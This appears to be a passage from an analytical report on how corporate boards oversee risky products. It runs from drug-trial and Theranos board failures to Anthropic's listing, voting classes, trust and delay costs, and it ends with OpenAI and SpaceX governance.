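Clovis's directors had far more relevant expertise than Boeing's or BP's, and they spent hours discussing rociletinib, the experimental lung cancer drug that failed. Clovis had no medicines on sale and depended largely on rociletinib. Eight of its nine directors had worked in drugs, medical technology or health care investment. Keith Flaherty taught at Harvard Medical School and had led early trials of new cancer drugs, Thorlef Spickschen had been a senior manager at Eli Lilly, and James Blair had sat on the boards of more than 40 life science companies.

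The main measure in Clovis's trial was the share of patients whose tumours shrank by a meaningful amount. The shareholders read the trial's rules to mean that shrinkage counted only if a second scan confirmed it. Clovis was racing AstraZeneca, whose rival drug had a confirmed rate of about 70 per cent, and Clovis published figures that included unconfirmed cases. Judge Slights's opinion in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2019) set out what the directors had allegedly seen.

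| Date | What the directors saw | What Clovis told the public |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 2014 | A rate of 58%, which managers expected to improve once patients had second and third scans | 58% |
| Autumn 2014 | A mixed rate of 63%, and a slide marked "Unconfirmed" | 67% |
| December 2014 | A forecast of less than 60% by March, and possibly less than 50% | Its annual report repeated the earlier figures |
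| April 2015 | Rates from 37.1% to 53.3% for different groups of patients | 59%, in the New England Journal of Medicine |
| July 2015 | Not established, though managers had a final figure of 42% | 60%, in a share prospectus that every director signed |
| October to November 2015 | 46%, including unconfirmed cases | 60%, then 28% to 34% on 16 November |

A director could have seen a problem without training in statistics. Another board report in 2014 estimated that 80 per cent of unconfirmed cases would later be confirmed. If all the cases behind the 58 per cent had been unconfirmed, the confirmed rate would have been about 46 per cent. According to Clovis's later settlement with the securities regulator, the confirmed rate was 40 per cent.

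The FDA began asking questions, and in November 2015 it told Clovis it would count only confirmed cases. When the company published the lower figures, its shares fell 70 per cent. Clovis withdrew its application the following May. The drug never went on sale, mainly because an outside regulator insisted on confirmed cases, which the directors had allegedly failed to do.

Slights had to decide only whether the shareholders' case could continue, so he assumed that their factual claims were true. He rejected the claim that Clovis had no oversight system, because a committee was responsible for compliance with FDA rules and the board reviewed the clinical trial at every meeting. But he allowed the claim that the directors had knowingly ignored warnings to proceed. He dismissed a separate claim that three directors and the finance chief had traded on inside information, because each of those directors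 had kept at least 96 per cent of their shares.

Slights did not find that any director had done wrong. The directors argued that the FDA had accepted unconfirmed figures as interim results, and he left that question for later. He also warned that the shareholders might struggle to show that the directors' inaction had caused the loss, because the drug may not have worked.

The Clovis directors' expertise counted against them. Slights thought it reasonable to infer that they understood the difference between confirmed and unconfirmed results, partly because the board "was comprised of experts". This gives directors with Narasimhan's background a personal reason to speak up about suspicious results, but it could also make some of them reluctant to join a risky company.

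If the allegations were true, more expertise would have achieved very little at Clovis, because the directors already had what they needed to object. Objecting would have threatened the company's most promising product while a competitor was ahead. AI developers face similar pressure whenever a rival is close to releasing a better model.

### Theranos

Theranos, which claimed that its machines could run many tests on a few drops of blood, had a more famous board whose expertise was less relevant. In 2014 its directors included William Foege, a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control, and Bill Frist, a transplant surgeon and former US Senate majority leader. Henry Kissinger, George Shultz, the former defence secretary William Perry and the retired general James Mattis were also members. Foege and Frist understood medicine, but checking that a blood test is accurate requires laboratory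 specialists.

Mattis testified at founder Elizabeth Holmes's 2021 fraud trial that he had thought Theranos ran its tests on its own machines. It actually ran most of them on ordinary equipment from other manufacturers. He said that eventually he no longer knew what to believe about the company.

One Theranos director, George Shultz, did get a specific warning. His grandson Tyler, who worked at the company, told him in 2014 that it was mishandling its quality checks, but Shultz believed Holmes instead. He had been a distinguished secretary of state, but he could judge a dispute about laboratory results only by deciding whom to trust.

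Even a convinced director could have done little alone. Holmes's shares carried 100 votes each, which gave her about 99 per cent of the vote and the power to replace the board. Theranos also faced less outside scrutiny than a drug company, because the FDA did not generally review tests that a laboratory designed and ran itself.

Former employees, a Wall Street Journal reporter and federal laboratory inspectors exposed the problems at Theranos. In January 2016 the inspectors' agency told the company that failings at its California laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy, and Theranos later voided two years of results from its own machines. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients.

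### Why oversight claims are hard to win

The Boeing and Clovis shareholders did unusually well. To win, they would have had to prove that directors acted in bad faith, which means the directors knew they were failing in their duty. Even extreme carelessness is not enough. Directors usually break no law by believing a misleading report.

Shareholders also need detailed evidence before their lawsuit can proceed. The right to sue normally belongs to the company, so they must first show that its directors couldn't judge the claim fairly. They can ask to inspect company records, and Clovis gave its shareholders about 3,000 pages. A 2025 change to Delaware law generally limits these requests to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, which makes it harder to find out what directors heard in conversation.

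Causation is also hard to prove. Friedlander told the Delaware Court of Chancery that blaming the directors for the first 737 MAX crash would have been very difficult, because he would have had to show that better oversight would have changed the plane in time. He thought the stronger claim was that they should have acted between the two crashes.

Even a successful shareholder lawsuit may cost directors little. Boeing's insurers paid the entire $237.5 million settlement, according to ISS. Clinton Krislov, representing a shareholder who objected to the settlement, put the company's losses at $23 billion. By that estimate, the payment covered about 1 per cent of them. He wanted at least a token contribution from Muilenburg, who had left with $62 million. The money went to Boeing rather than to the victims' families, because these lawsuits compensate the company for its own losses. If an AI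 model harmed thousands of people without costing its developer any money, shareholders would have no company loss to recover.

### What the duty asks of an AI developer's directors

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations, so the oversight duty applies to their directors. Dangerous models are clearly a central risk for both companies. A board with no system for learning about such models would risk breaching that duty, but each board already has a committee and regular reports.

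Delaware judges give directors a lot of freedom to take business risks and much less freedom to ignore signs that the company is breaking the law. When hardly any law covered the release of AI models, directors could have described a dangerous release as a business risk. California's SB 53 makes that harder because it penalises large developers that break their own published safety frameworks.

Clovis chose its own trial rules, but Slights still treated the alleged failure to follow them as a serious regulatory matter. A court could treat an AI developer's safety framework the same way. Directors would be most exposed to liability if the minutes showed that they knew the company was breaking its framework and did nothing. They would be much safer if they had carefully considered an equally dangerous release that the framework allowed. The duty therefore gives directors a good reason to enforce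 the framework, but a much weaker reason to make it stricter.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company broke its own internal policies, and the company's directors can't now claim to have missed that warning.

Law firms that advise boards on AI have mostly responded to these cases by recommending that boards make a committee responsible, schedule reports from managers, and record the discussion in the minutes. These steps protect directors in court and probably help a little with safety, since a manager who must report every quarter has to write something down. But they did not prevent the failures at Clovis, whose board had the committee, the reports and the discussion, or at BP, whose board had most of them.

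### What the failures have in common

| Case | Whether a warning reached the directors in time | Who or what forced a change |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing, first crash | No sign of it | Nothing until the second crash |
| Boeing, second crash | Yes, the first crash | Regulators, by grounding the planes |
| Boeing, door plug | Not established | The FAA, by limiting production |
| BP | No sign of it | The blowout |
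| Clovis | Yes, according to the complaint | The FDA |
| Theranos | Yes, to at least one director | Employees, a reporter and inspectors |

Lack of information is only part of the explanation. Better reporting might have helped BP's directors, and Boeing's before the first crash. But Boeing's directors then had more than four months to consider that crash, and Clovis's directors allegedly had slides labelled "Unconfirmed". At both companies, acting on the warning would have been extremely expensive, and managers were telling the board it was unnecessary. This supports Helen Toner's view that a company's own governance tends to give way when a lot of money is at stake.

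None of these four boards had a trusted source of technical advice that was independent of management and covered the activity that went wrong. BP's board came closest, but its expert was examining refineries. Directors at an AI developer could ask for such advice and for an agreed stopping point, like those used in drug trials. They would still need the authority to enforce that stopping point, which Theranos's directors lacked.

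Cases like these can be seriously misleading, because people investigate boards after disasters and rarely investigate boards whose companies had none. Suppose 100 boards with expert directors each faced one fatal hazard, and 90 caught it. The other ten would produce lawsuits, official reports and books, and someone who read only those would conclude that expert directors always fail.

Successful prevention usually becomes visible only by chance. In the late 1960s the engineer Yanosuke Hirai insisted that the Onagawa nuclear power station in Japan be built nearly 15 metres above the sea, higher than his colleagues thought necessary. His caution would have looked like a waste of money if a tsunami of about 13 metres had not struck the coast there in 2011. Onagawa shut down safely, although it was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down.

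The four companies therefore show that expert directors are sometimes not enough, but not how often such directors succeed. Aviation partly avoids this problem by collecting confidential reports of near misses, which are far more common than crashes. The closest public equivalent from AI developers is Zico Kolter's testimony about two formal requests for delay, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether either request prevented an accident.

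## What a stock market listing does to directors' safety decisions

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. People disagree about whether the listing will help a director who wants to hold back a model. Some think it will, because the company must publish more information and investors can sue its directors over what it publishes. Others expect investors to count on a certain revenue each quarter and to sell their shares when a delayed model makes the company miss it.

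*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) includes both views. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that "we are going to get a lot more information", partly because companies answer investors' questions to win their trust. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thought the real test would come when public benefit "becomes costly". There is little precedent because the public benefit corporations already listed, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller than Anthropic.

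Securities law gives directors a personal reason to check what the company publishes. If an S-1 contains a serious falsehood, people who bought the shares can claim damages from anyone who was a director when the S-1 took effect, unless that director had investigated and reasonably believed the statement was true. Sharma notes that Anthropic's S-1 describes safety assessments that may lead the company to delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model. A director who doubted that description had a good reason to ask for examples before the company filed.

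Liability can also make companies' public statements blander. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. He also reports that investors expected so much of Anthropic that 45 per cent revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026 counted as a disappointment, and the company's value implied by prediction markets fell by about 4 per cent.

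### Who can remove a director

How much a director cares about disappointing investors depends partly on whether those investors can vote the director out. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Anthropic's five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders' ordinary shares | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
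| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote, including the vote for three directors |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the authorised board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires |

The founders' Class F share protects the whole board from investors. New share issues can't dilute it, and if four of the seven founders agree, they win any general vote, however public shareholders vote. If fewer than four agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's, so a proposal with 60 per cent of the public vote would pass with 60 per cent overall.

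The same share does not protect an outside director from the founders. Yasmin Razavi, the venture investor on the board, used to depend on the preferred shareholders for her seat and would now need the founders' support to keep it.

Founder control doesn't necessarily make a company cautious. Mark Zuckerberg, who has a majority of the votes at Meta, kept spending billions of dollars on virtual reality in 2022 while the company's shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value. Anthropic's founders could ignore investors to withhold a model, or to release one that the outside directors thought dangerous. Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80 per cent. Afterwards they would own about 2 per cent and still control more than half the general vote. The smaller stake would reduce both what they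 could gain from a hasty release and what they could lose from a bad one.

The trust's share is the best protection outside directors have, because it protects them from both investors and founders. Public investors can't vote on the directors the trust chooses, so they couldn't remove Vas Narasimhan from the board even if Anthropic's share price halved after a delay. But Gadinis told Ortutay that if the trust disagreed with the directors, it "may not be able to remove a majority" of them.

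The trust can't fill or empty its fourth board seat without the consent of the board's nominating committee or, if the committee objects, a vote of employees. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose a company's board candidates, but it exempts controlled companies. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. Ortutay reports that the founders will probably control that committee.

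The exemption exists because of the trust, but it has given the founders more influence over one of the trust's own seats. It doesn't protect an outside director from either the trust or the founders. Whoever holds the fourth seat is fairly secure, since the trust can't easily remove them alone and the founders can't remove them without the trust. But anyone hoping to be nominated for the seat has a reason to please the founders.

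The safety and risk committee is in a better position because both of the members KSL lists, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, are outside directors. But if the two disagreed about a model, the committee would have no majority.

### How the trust could lose its power

The trust protects directors only while it can elect them. Its designers let a supermajority of stockholders override it and, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, set the required majority to rise as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. loops found no such mechanism in the company's certificate as it stood in early October 2026. That certificate required both the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes to convert the trust's share into an ordinary one. loops therefore presumed that the trust agreement set out how to dissolve the trust.

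Who could reach a supermajority depends on whether the count includes the founders' share. If it does, investors can't reach even half without the founders, and the founders can't get far past half without investors. An outside director would then be fairly safe from either group alone but not from both together. Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 took a similar alliance of executives, staff and investors. If the count excludes the founders' share, large investors could act without the founders. Stokel-Walker says changing the structure would be very difficult because several parties would have to agree.

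Outside shareholders can do little to defend the trust in court, because they can sue only if they have held 10 per cent of the relevant votes for a year. The count excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares that trustees own. If, for illustration, 10 billion shares remained, a tenth of them would have cost $83 billion at the offer price of $83. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the chip company Broadcom bought about $1 billion of shares, which would be about an eightieth of what it needed in this example. Nobody who bought in the listing could qualify before November 2027. The threshold spares directors some lawsuits from investors, but it also makes the trust's directors more vulnerable to the founders, because few outsiders could sue if the founders broke the agreement.

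The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in their joint company. Anthropic's board will then split into three groups of similar size, with directors serving staggered three-year terms. Most large American companies have instead moved towards electing every director each year. Staggered terms protect directors from hostile investors, who can contest only about a third of the seats at a time. They don't protect directors from the founders, most of whom will have left by then. They could also keep a complacent director in place for three years, though the trust could still remove its own directors.

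### What investors asked about the board

Investors had little time to study Anthropic's voting arrangements. On 6 September 2026, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* noted that no public document yet contained the founders' voting terms. Later that month, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported the planned 50.1% and a special class of shares that would let employees break ties on some issues. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October, 24 days before trading began.

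Earlier in October, Anthropic's executives had met investors to gauge their interest and, according to Bilanz, stressed fast-growing revenue and improving technology. A New York Times article, also published in The Irish Times as *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), predicted that the company would spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience as it burned billions of dollars. Investors who have agreed to be patient about spending may also tolerate a delayed model, but they may equally feel they have been patient enough.

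PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies for investors, gave Anthropic 8.0 for "governance optionality" before the S-1 came out. It expected the filing to move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard, so the score could fall by 2.5 points but rise by only 0.5. The result depended on whether Anthropic had finished converting its corporate form, whether the founders would get control through a special share class, and whether the trust would keep its status. None of these unknowns concerned directors' careers. PitchBook was also measuring governance as an investor would, so a low score would not have meant that the board was bad at safety.

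It would be hard to measure how much investors value a director like Narasimhan. Economists usually look at how a company's share price moves on the day it announces an appointment, but Anthropic had no public share price when it appointed him in April. They could try this with the next director, though the price can move a lot in a day. On 20 November, the shares fell back to around $83 and then closed at $88.91, a swing of about 7 per cent. A director who raised the company's value by half a per cent would add more than $7 billion for shareholders, yet the effect would be too small to detect among swings that large.

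Large investors usually object to the unequal voting rights in a structure like Anthropic's. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, has long opposed unequal votes unless they expire within seven years. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises funds on how to vote, generally recommends opposing directors at companies whose unequal voting rights have no reasonable time limit. The founders' share at Anthropic has no fixed expiry date, but a protest vote would achieve little because public shareholders help elect only three directors and the founders can outvote them.

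Investors often buy such shares anyway. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to the finance professor Jay Ritter's figures, which Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, technology companies with several share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4. These returns don't measure safety, and the difference may arise because strong companies find it easier to insist on founder control. But the returns do suggest that investors won't necessarily pay less for a developer's shares if they have no say in some of its decisions.

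### The Ben & Jerry's precedent

The most detailed criticism from the investors' side came before the S-1. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) examine companies that raise money from investors and then let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up for a mission. They count only one such company before OpenAI and Anthropic.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could overrule it to protect the ice cream brand's social mission. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, recounts that the board used this power in 2021, when it refused to renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts followed, several American states sold their pension funds' holdings, and Unilever lost between $20 billion and $26 billion in market value over the following months. Unilever then gave the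 Israeli company permanent rights to the brand, against the board's wishes, and later spun off its ice cream business.

Fried thinks OpenAI's directors made the same mistake when they dismissed Altman. A director at an AI developer could reasonably conclude that such a strong power may work only once. But the Ben & Jerry's dispute probably doesn't explain all of Unilever's losses, because investors also disliked its failed attempt to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business in the same period. With only three companies to compare, one board's bad decision can heavily affect the results.

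Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement because of the investors' supermajority, which he calls a kill switch. If investors really disliked what the trust was planning, he told Gioino, "the guardians will back off". He thinks this makes the structure workable. But it is a serious flaw for someone worried about a dangerous release, because investors are most likely to object when a delay is expensive.

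In the podcast *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, Frazier (2026) asked Roberto Tallarita, who studies corporate governance at Harvard, what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicted sharply with profit. Tallarita's earlier research gives some reason for pessimism. With Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, he studied more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms in US states that allowed directors to consider employees and communities as well as shareholders. The directors negotiated gains for shareholders, and often for executives and themselves, but very little for anyone else. Anthropic's directors must consider people other than shareholders, which is a stronger rule, but only shareholders can enforce it.

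### What a 90-day delay would cost

Sharma wants boards to request a calculation before a launch that would include the computing bills that continue during a delay, the promises made to customers, and the effects on cash, financial forecasts and executives' pay. Anthropic's published figures allow a rough version.

The company had $131 billion before the listing and, Zinner reports, expected to keep roughly $117 billion from the share sale. That makes about $248 billion, ignoring anything it spent in between. Mowshowitz reports that it had third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent.

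The remaining assumptions are illustrative. Suppose a new model, launched on time, would raise revenue by 25 per cent in the next quarter, to $21 billion. Suppose also that Anthropic has already committed to the larger business's costs of $18.7 billion and can't cut any of them during a delay.

| During the 90 days | Revenue | Operating result | Lost revenue as a share of $248 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
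| The model launches on time | $21.0 billion | $2.3 billion profit | None |
| The model is late and revenue stays flat | $16.8 billion | $1.9 billion loss | 1.7% |
| The model is late and revenue falls by a fifth | $13.4 billion | $5.3 billion loss | 3.0% |
| Anthropic withdraws every model it sells | Nothing | $18.7 billion loss | 8.5% |

On these figures, Anthropic could pay for a 90-day delay, and a manager who told the board otherwise would be wrong. The company could shut down its whole business for a quarter and still have more than nine-tenths of its money.

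The table understates the cost if each quarter's growth builds on the last. If revenue would otherwise have kept growing by 25 per cent a quarter, and the delay pushes every later quarter's growth back by three months, revenue over the first year would be about $24 billion lower, nearly six times the loss in the first quarter. That is still only about a tenth of Anthropic's cash.

If revenue stopped growing for long, however, Anthropic could run out of money. Paying its $800 billion of computing commitments evenly over eight years, plus $20 billion a year in other costs, would require $120 billion a year. Revenue at its third-quarter level would bring in about $67 billion a year. At that rate, the company would run out of money in under five years, with more than three years of computing bills still to come. The directors can therefore afford to delay one or more models, but not to stop growing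 for good.

Some of the other costs are smaller than they look. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) reports that Broadcom has offered up to $42 billion of financing for chips at 9 per cent interest. If Anthropic borrowed all of it, the interest over 90 days would be about $900 million, which would be added to the debt rather than paid in cash. Rijo also reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which gives Anthropic a reason to avoid delay that is unrelated to the stock market.

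The listing probably reduced this kind of pressure. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, and Zinner explains that this cut what Anthropic could still request under a conditional financing agreement from $20 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic now has that money without the conditions. A listed company with $248 billion may be freer to delay a model than a private one that depends on a few large funders.

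A fall in the share price is harder to ignore than lost revenue. Pfizer's shares fell about 11 per cent when it abandoned torcetrapib. At $88.91 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, so the same percentage fall would erase roughly $166 billion, about 40 times the revenue lost in the first quarter of the delay. Shareholders would bear that loss, not Anthropic itself, but they include employees, some of whom might leave for a rival whose shares were rising. A rich company can cover lost revenue from its savings, but it can't as easily replace a research team or win back customers who have rebuilt their software around a competitor's model.

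A board could prepare for this by refusing to let managers tell investors when a model will launch, so that a delay would not break a public promise. Google similarly declined to give investors quarterly earnings forecasts when it went public in 2004. The directors who set executives' pay could also make sure that revenue lost to a safety delay does not reduce bonuses. Neither step requires expertise in drugs or banking, though a drug executive probably has more experience than most people in explaining product delays to investors.

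### Whether listed companies are less safe

Researchers have studied stock market pressure and safety mainly by counting workplace injuries. In a 2017 study, Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel compared injury records from American workplaces with analysts' profit forecasts for the companies that owned them. Injury rates were roughly 5 to 15 per cent higher at companies that only just met or beat the forecast than at companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. At the companies that only just met or beat it, employees had heavier workloads and managers had cut spending they could easily postpone, which may have included spending on safety.

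In a 2005 survey by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, 80 per cent of about 400 finance executives said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet a profit target. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be cutting a week of safety tests.

In a 2021 study, Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw examined companies that private equity firms bought and took off the stock market. Injury rates at these companies fell substantially and stayed lower, but they did not fall at companies that were already private when private equity firms bought them. If the new owners were better at safety, both groups should have improved, so this is fairly good evidence that leaving the stock market helped. However, private equity firms might have picked listed companies whose safety was easiest to improve.

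Cohn and Wardlaw found in an earlier study that injuries rose when companies had more debt or less cash coming in. Anthropic's $248 billion should help in that respect. Going public may therefore improve a company's safety by bringing in money, but also harm it by adding targets to meet. Which effect is larger could depend on how short of money the company was before.

Shai Bernstein's 2015 study estimated the effect of a listing by comparing companies that filed to go public and did so with companies that filed and then withdrew. He used swings in the Nasdaq index soon after each filing, which led some companies to withdraw for reasons unrelated to their own quality. The companies that listed went on to produce less important inventions, and many of their best inventors left. Bernstein studied patents rather than safety, but an AI developer's directors depend on researchers to tell them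 about dangerous models. If safety researchers leave once they can sell their shares, a listing could weaken the board even if its directors stay the same.

An employer pays for some work injuries through insurance and lost work, but misuse of an AI model may cost its developer nothing. Companies could therefore have a stronger incentive to cut corners on AI safety than on factory safety before a results announcement.

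### OpenAI's planned listing

OpenAI has also filed confidentially to go public, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. A listing would not by itself end the Safety and Security Committee's power to stop a release, because that power comes from OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general and from the OpenAI Foundation's control of the company. Public shareholders could not replace the committee's members, and they could not replace the company's directors as long as the Foundation kept its right to appoint all of them.

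Fried thinks the agreements are easier to change than they look. In June 2026 he told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify them. California has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and an attorney general who accuses a company of poor oversight seems unlikely to weaken its safety committee soon. But the committee is supposed to outlast the current attorneys general, and their successors might decide differently.

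The Foundation also has a weakness that Anthropic's trust lacks. A delay can't make the trust richer or poorer because its share has no economic value, but the Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion in September. If a delayed model cut the share price by 10 per cent, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion, many times what it planned to give away in a year. Its directors would have to weigh a model's safety knowing that a delay could shrink the charity's assets, though the agreements forbid them to consider anything but the mission.

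Disclosure could do more good at OpenAI than it has at Anthropic. A company must normally attach its most important contracts to an S-1, and Anthropic's trust agreement became public that way after three years of secrecy. OpenAI might have to publish the contract giving the committee its right to approve company actions. Outsiders could then see how far that right extends.

### SpaceX

SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026. Elon Musk held about 79 per cent of SpaceX's votes in the years before it acquired xAI, and the company has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's Foundation. A chief executive with that much control can ignore investors who press for an earlier model release, but can also replace any director who wants to delay it.

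Shareholders may find it harder to sue SpaceX's directors, too. The company moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so the Delaware cases on directors' oversight duty do not bind the courts that would hear a claim. A Texas law passed in 2025 lets a listed company set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3 per cent of its shares, for anyone who sues on its behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3 per cent would be $30 billion of stock. An outside director at SpaceX who thought a new Grok model was unsafe could use the company's disclosure duties to demand accurate statements about the model, but would need Musk's agreement to block its release.
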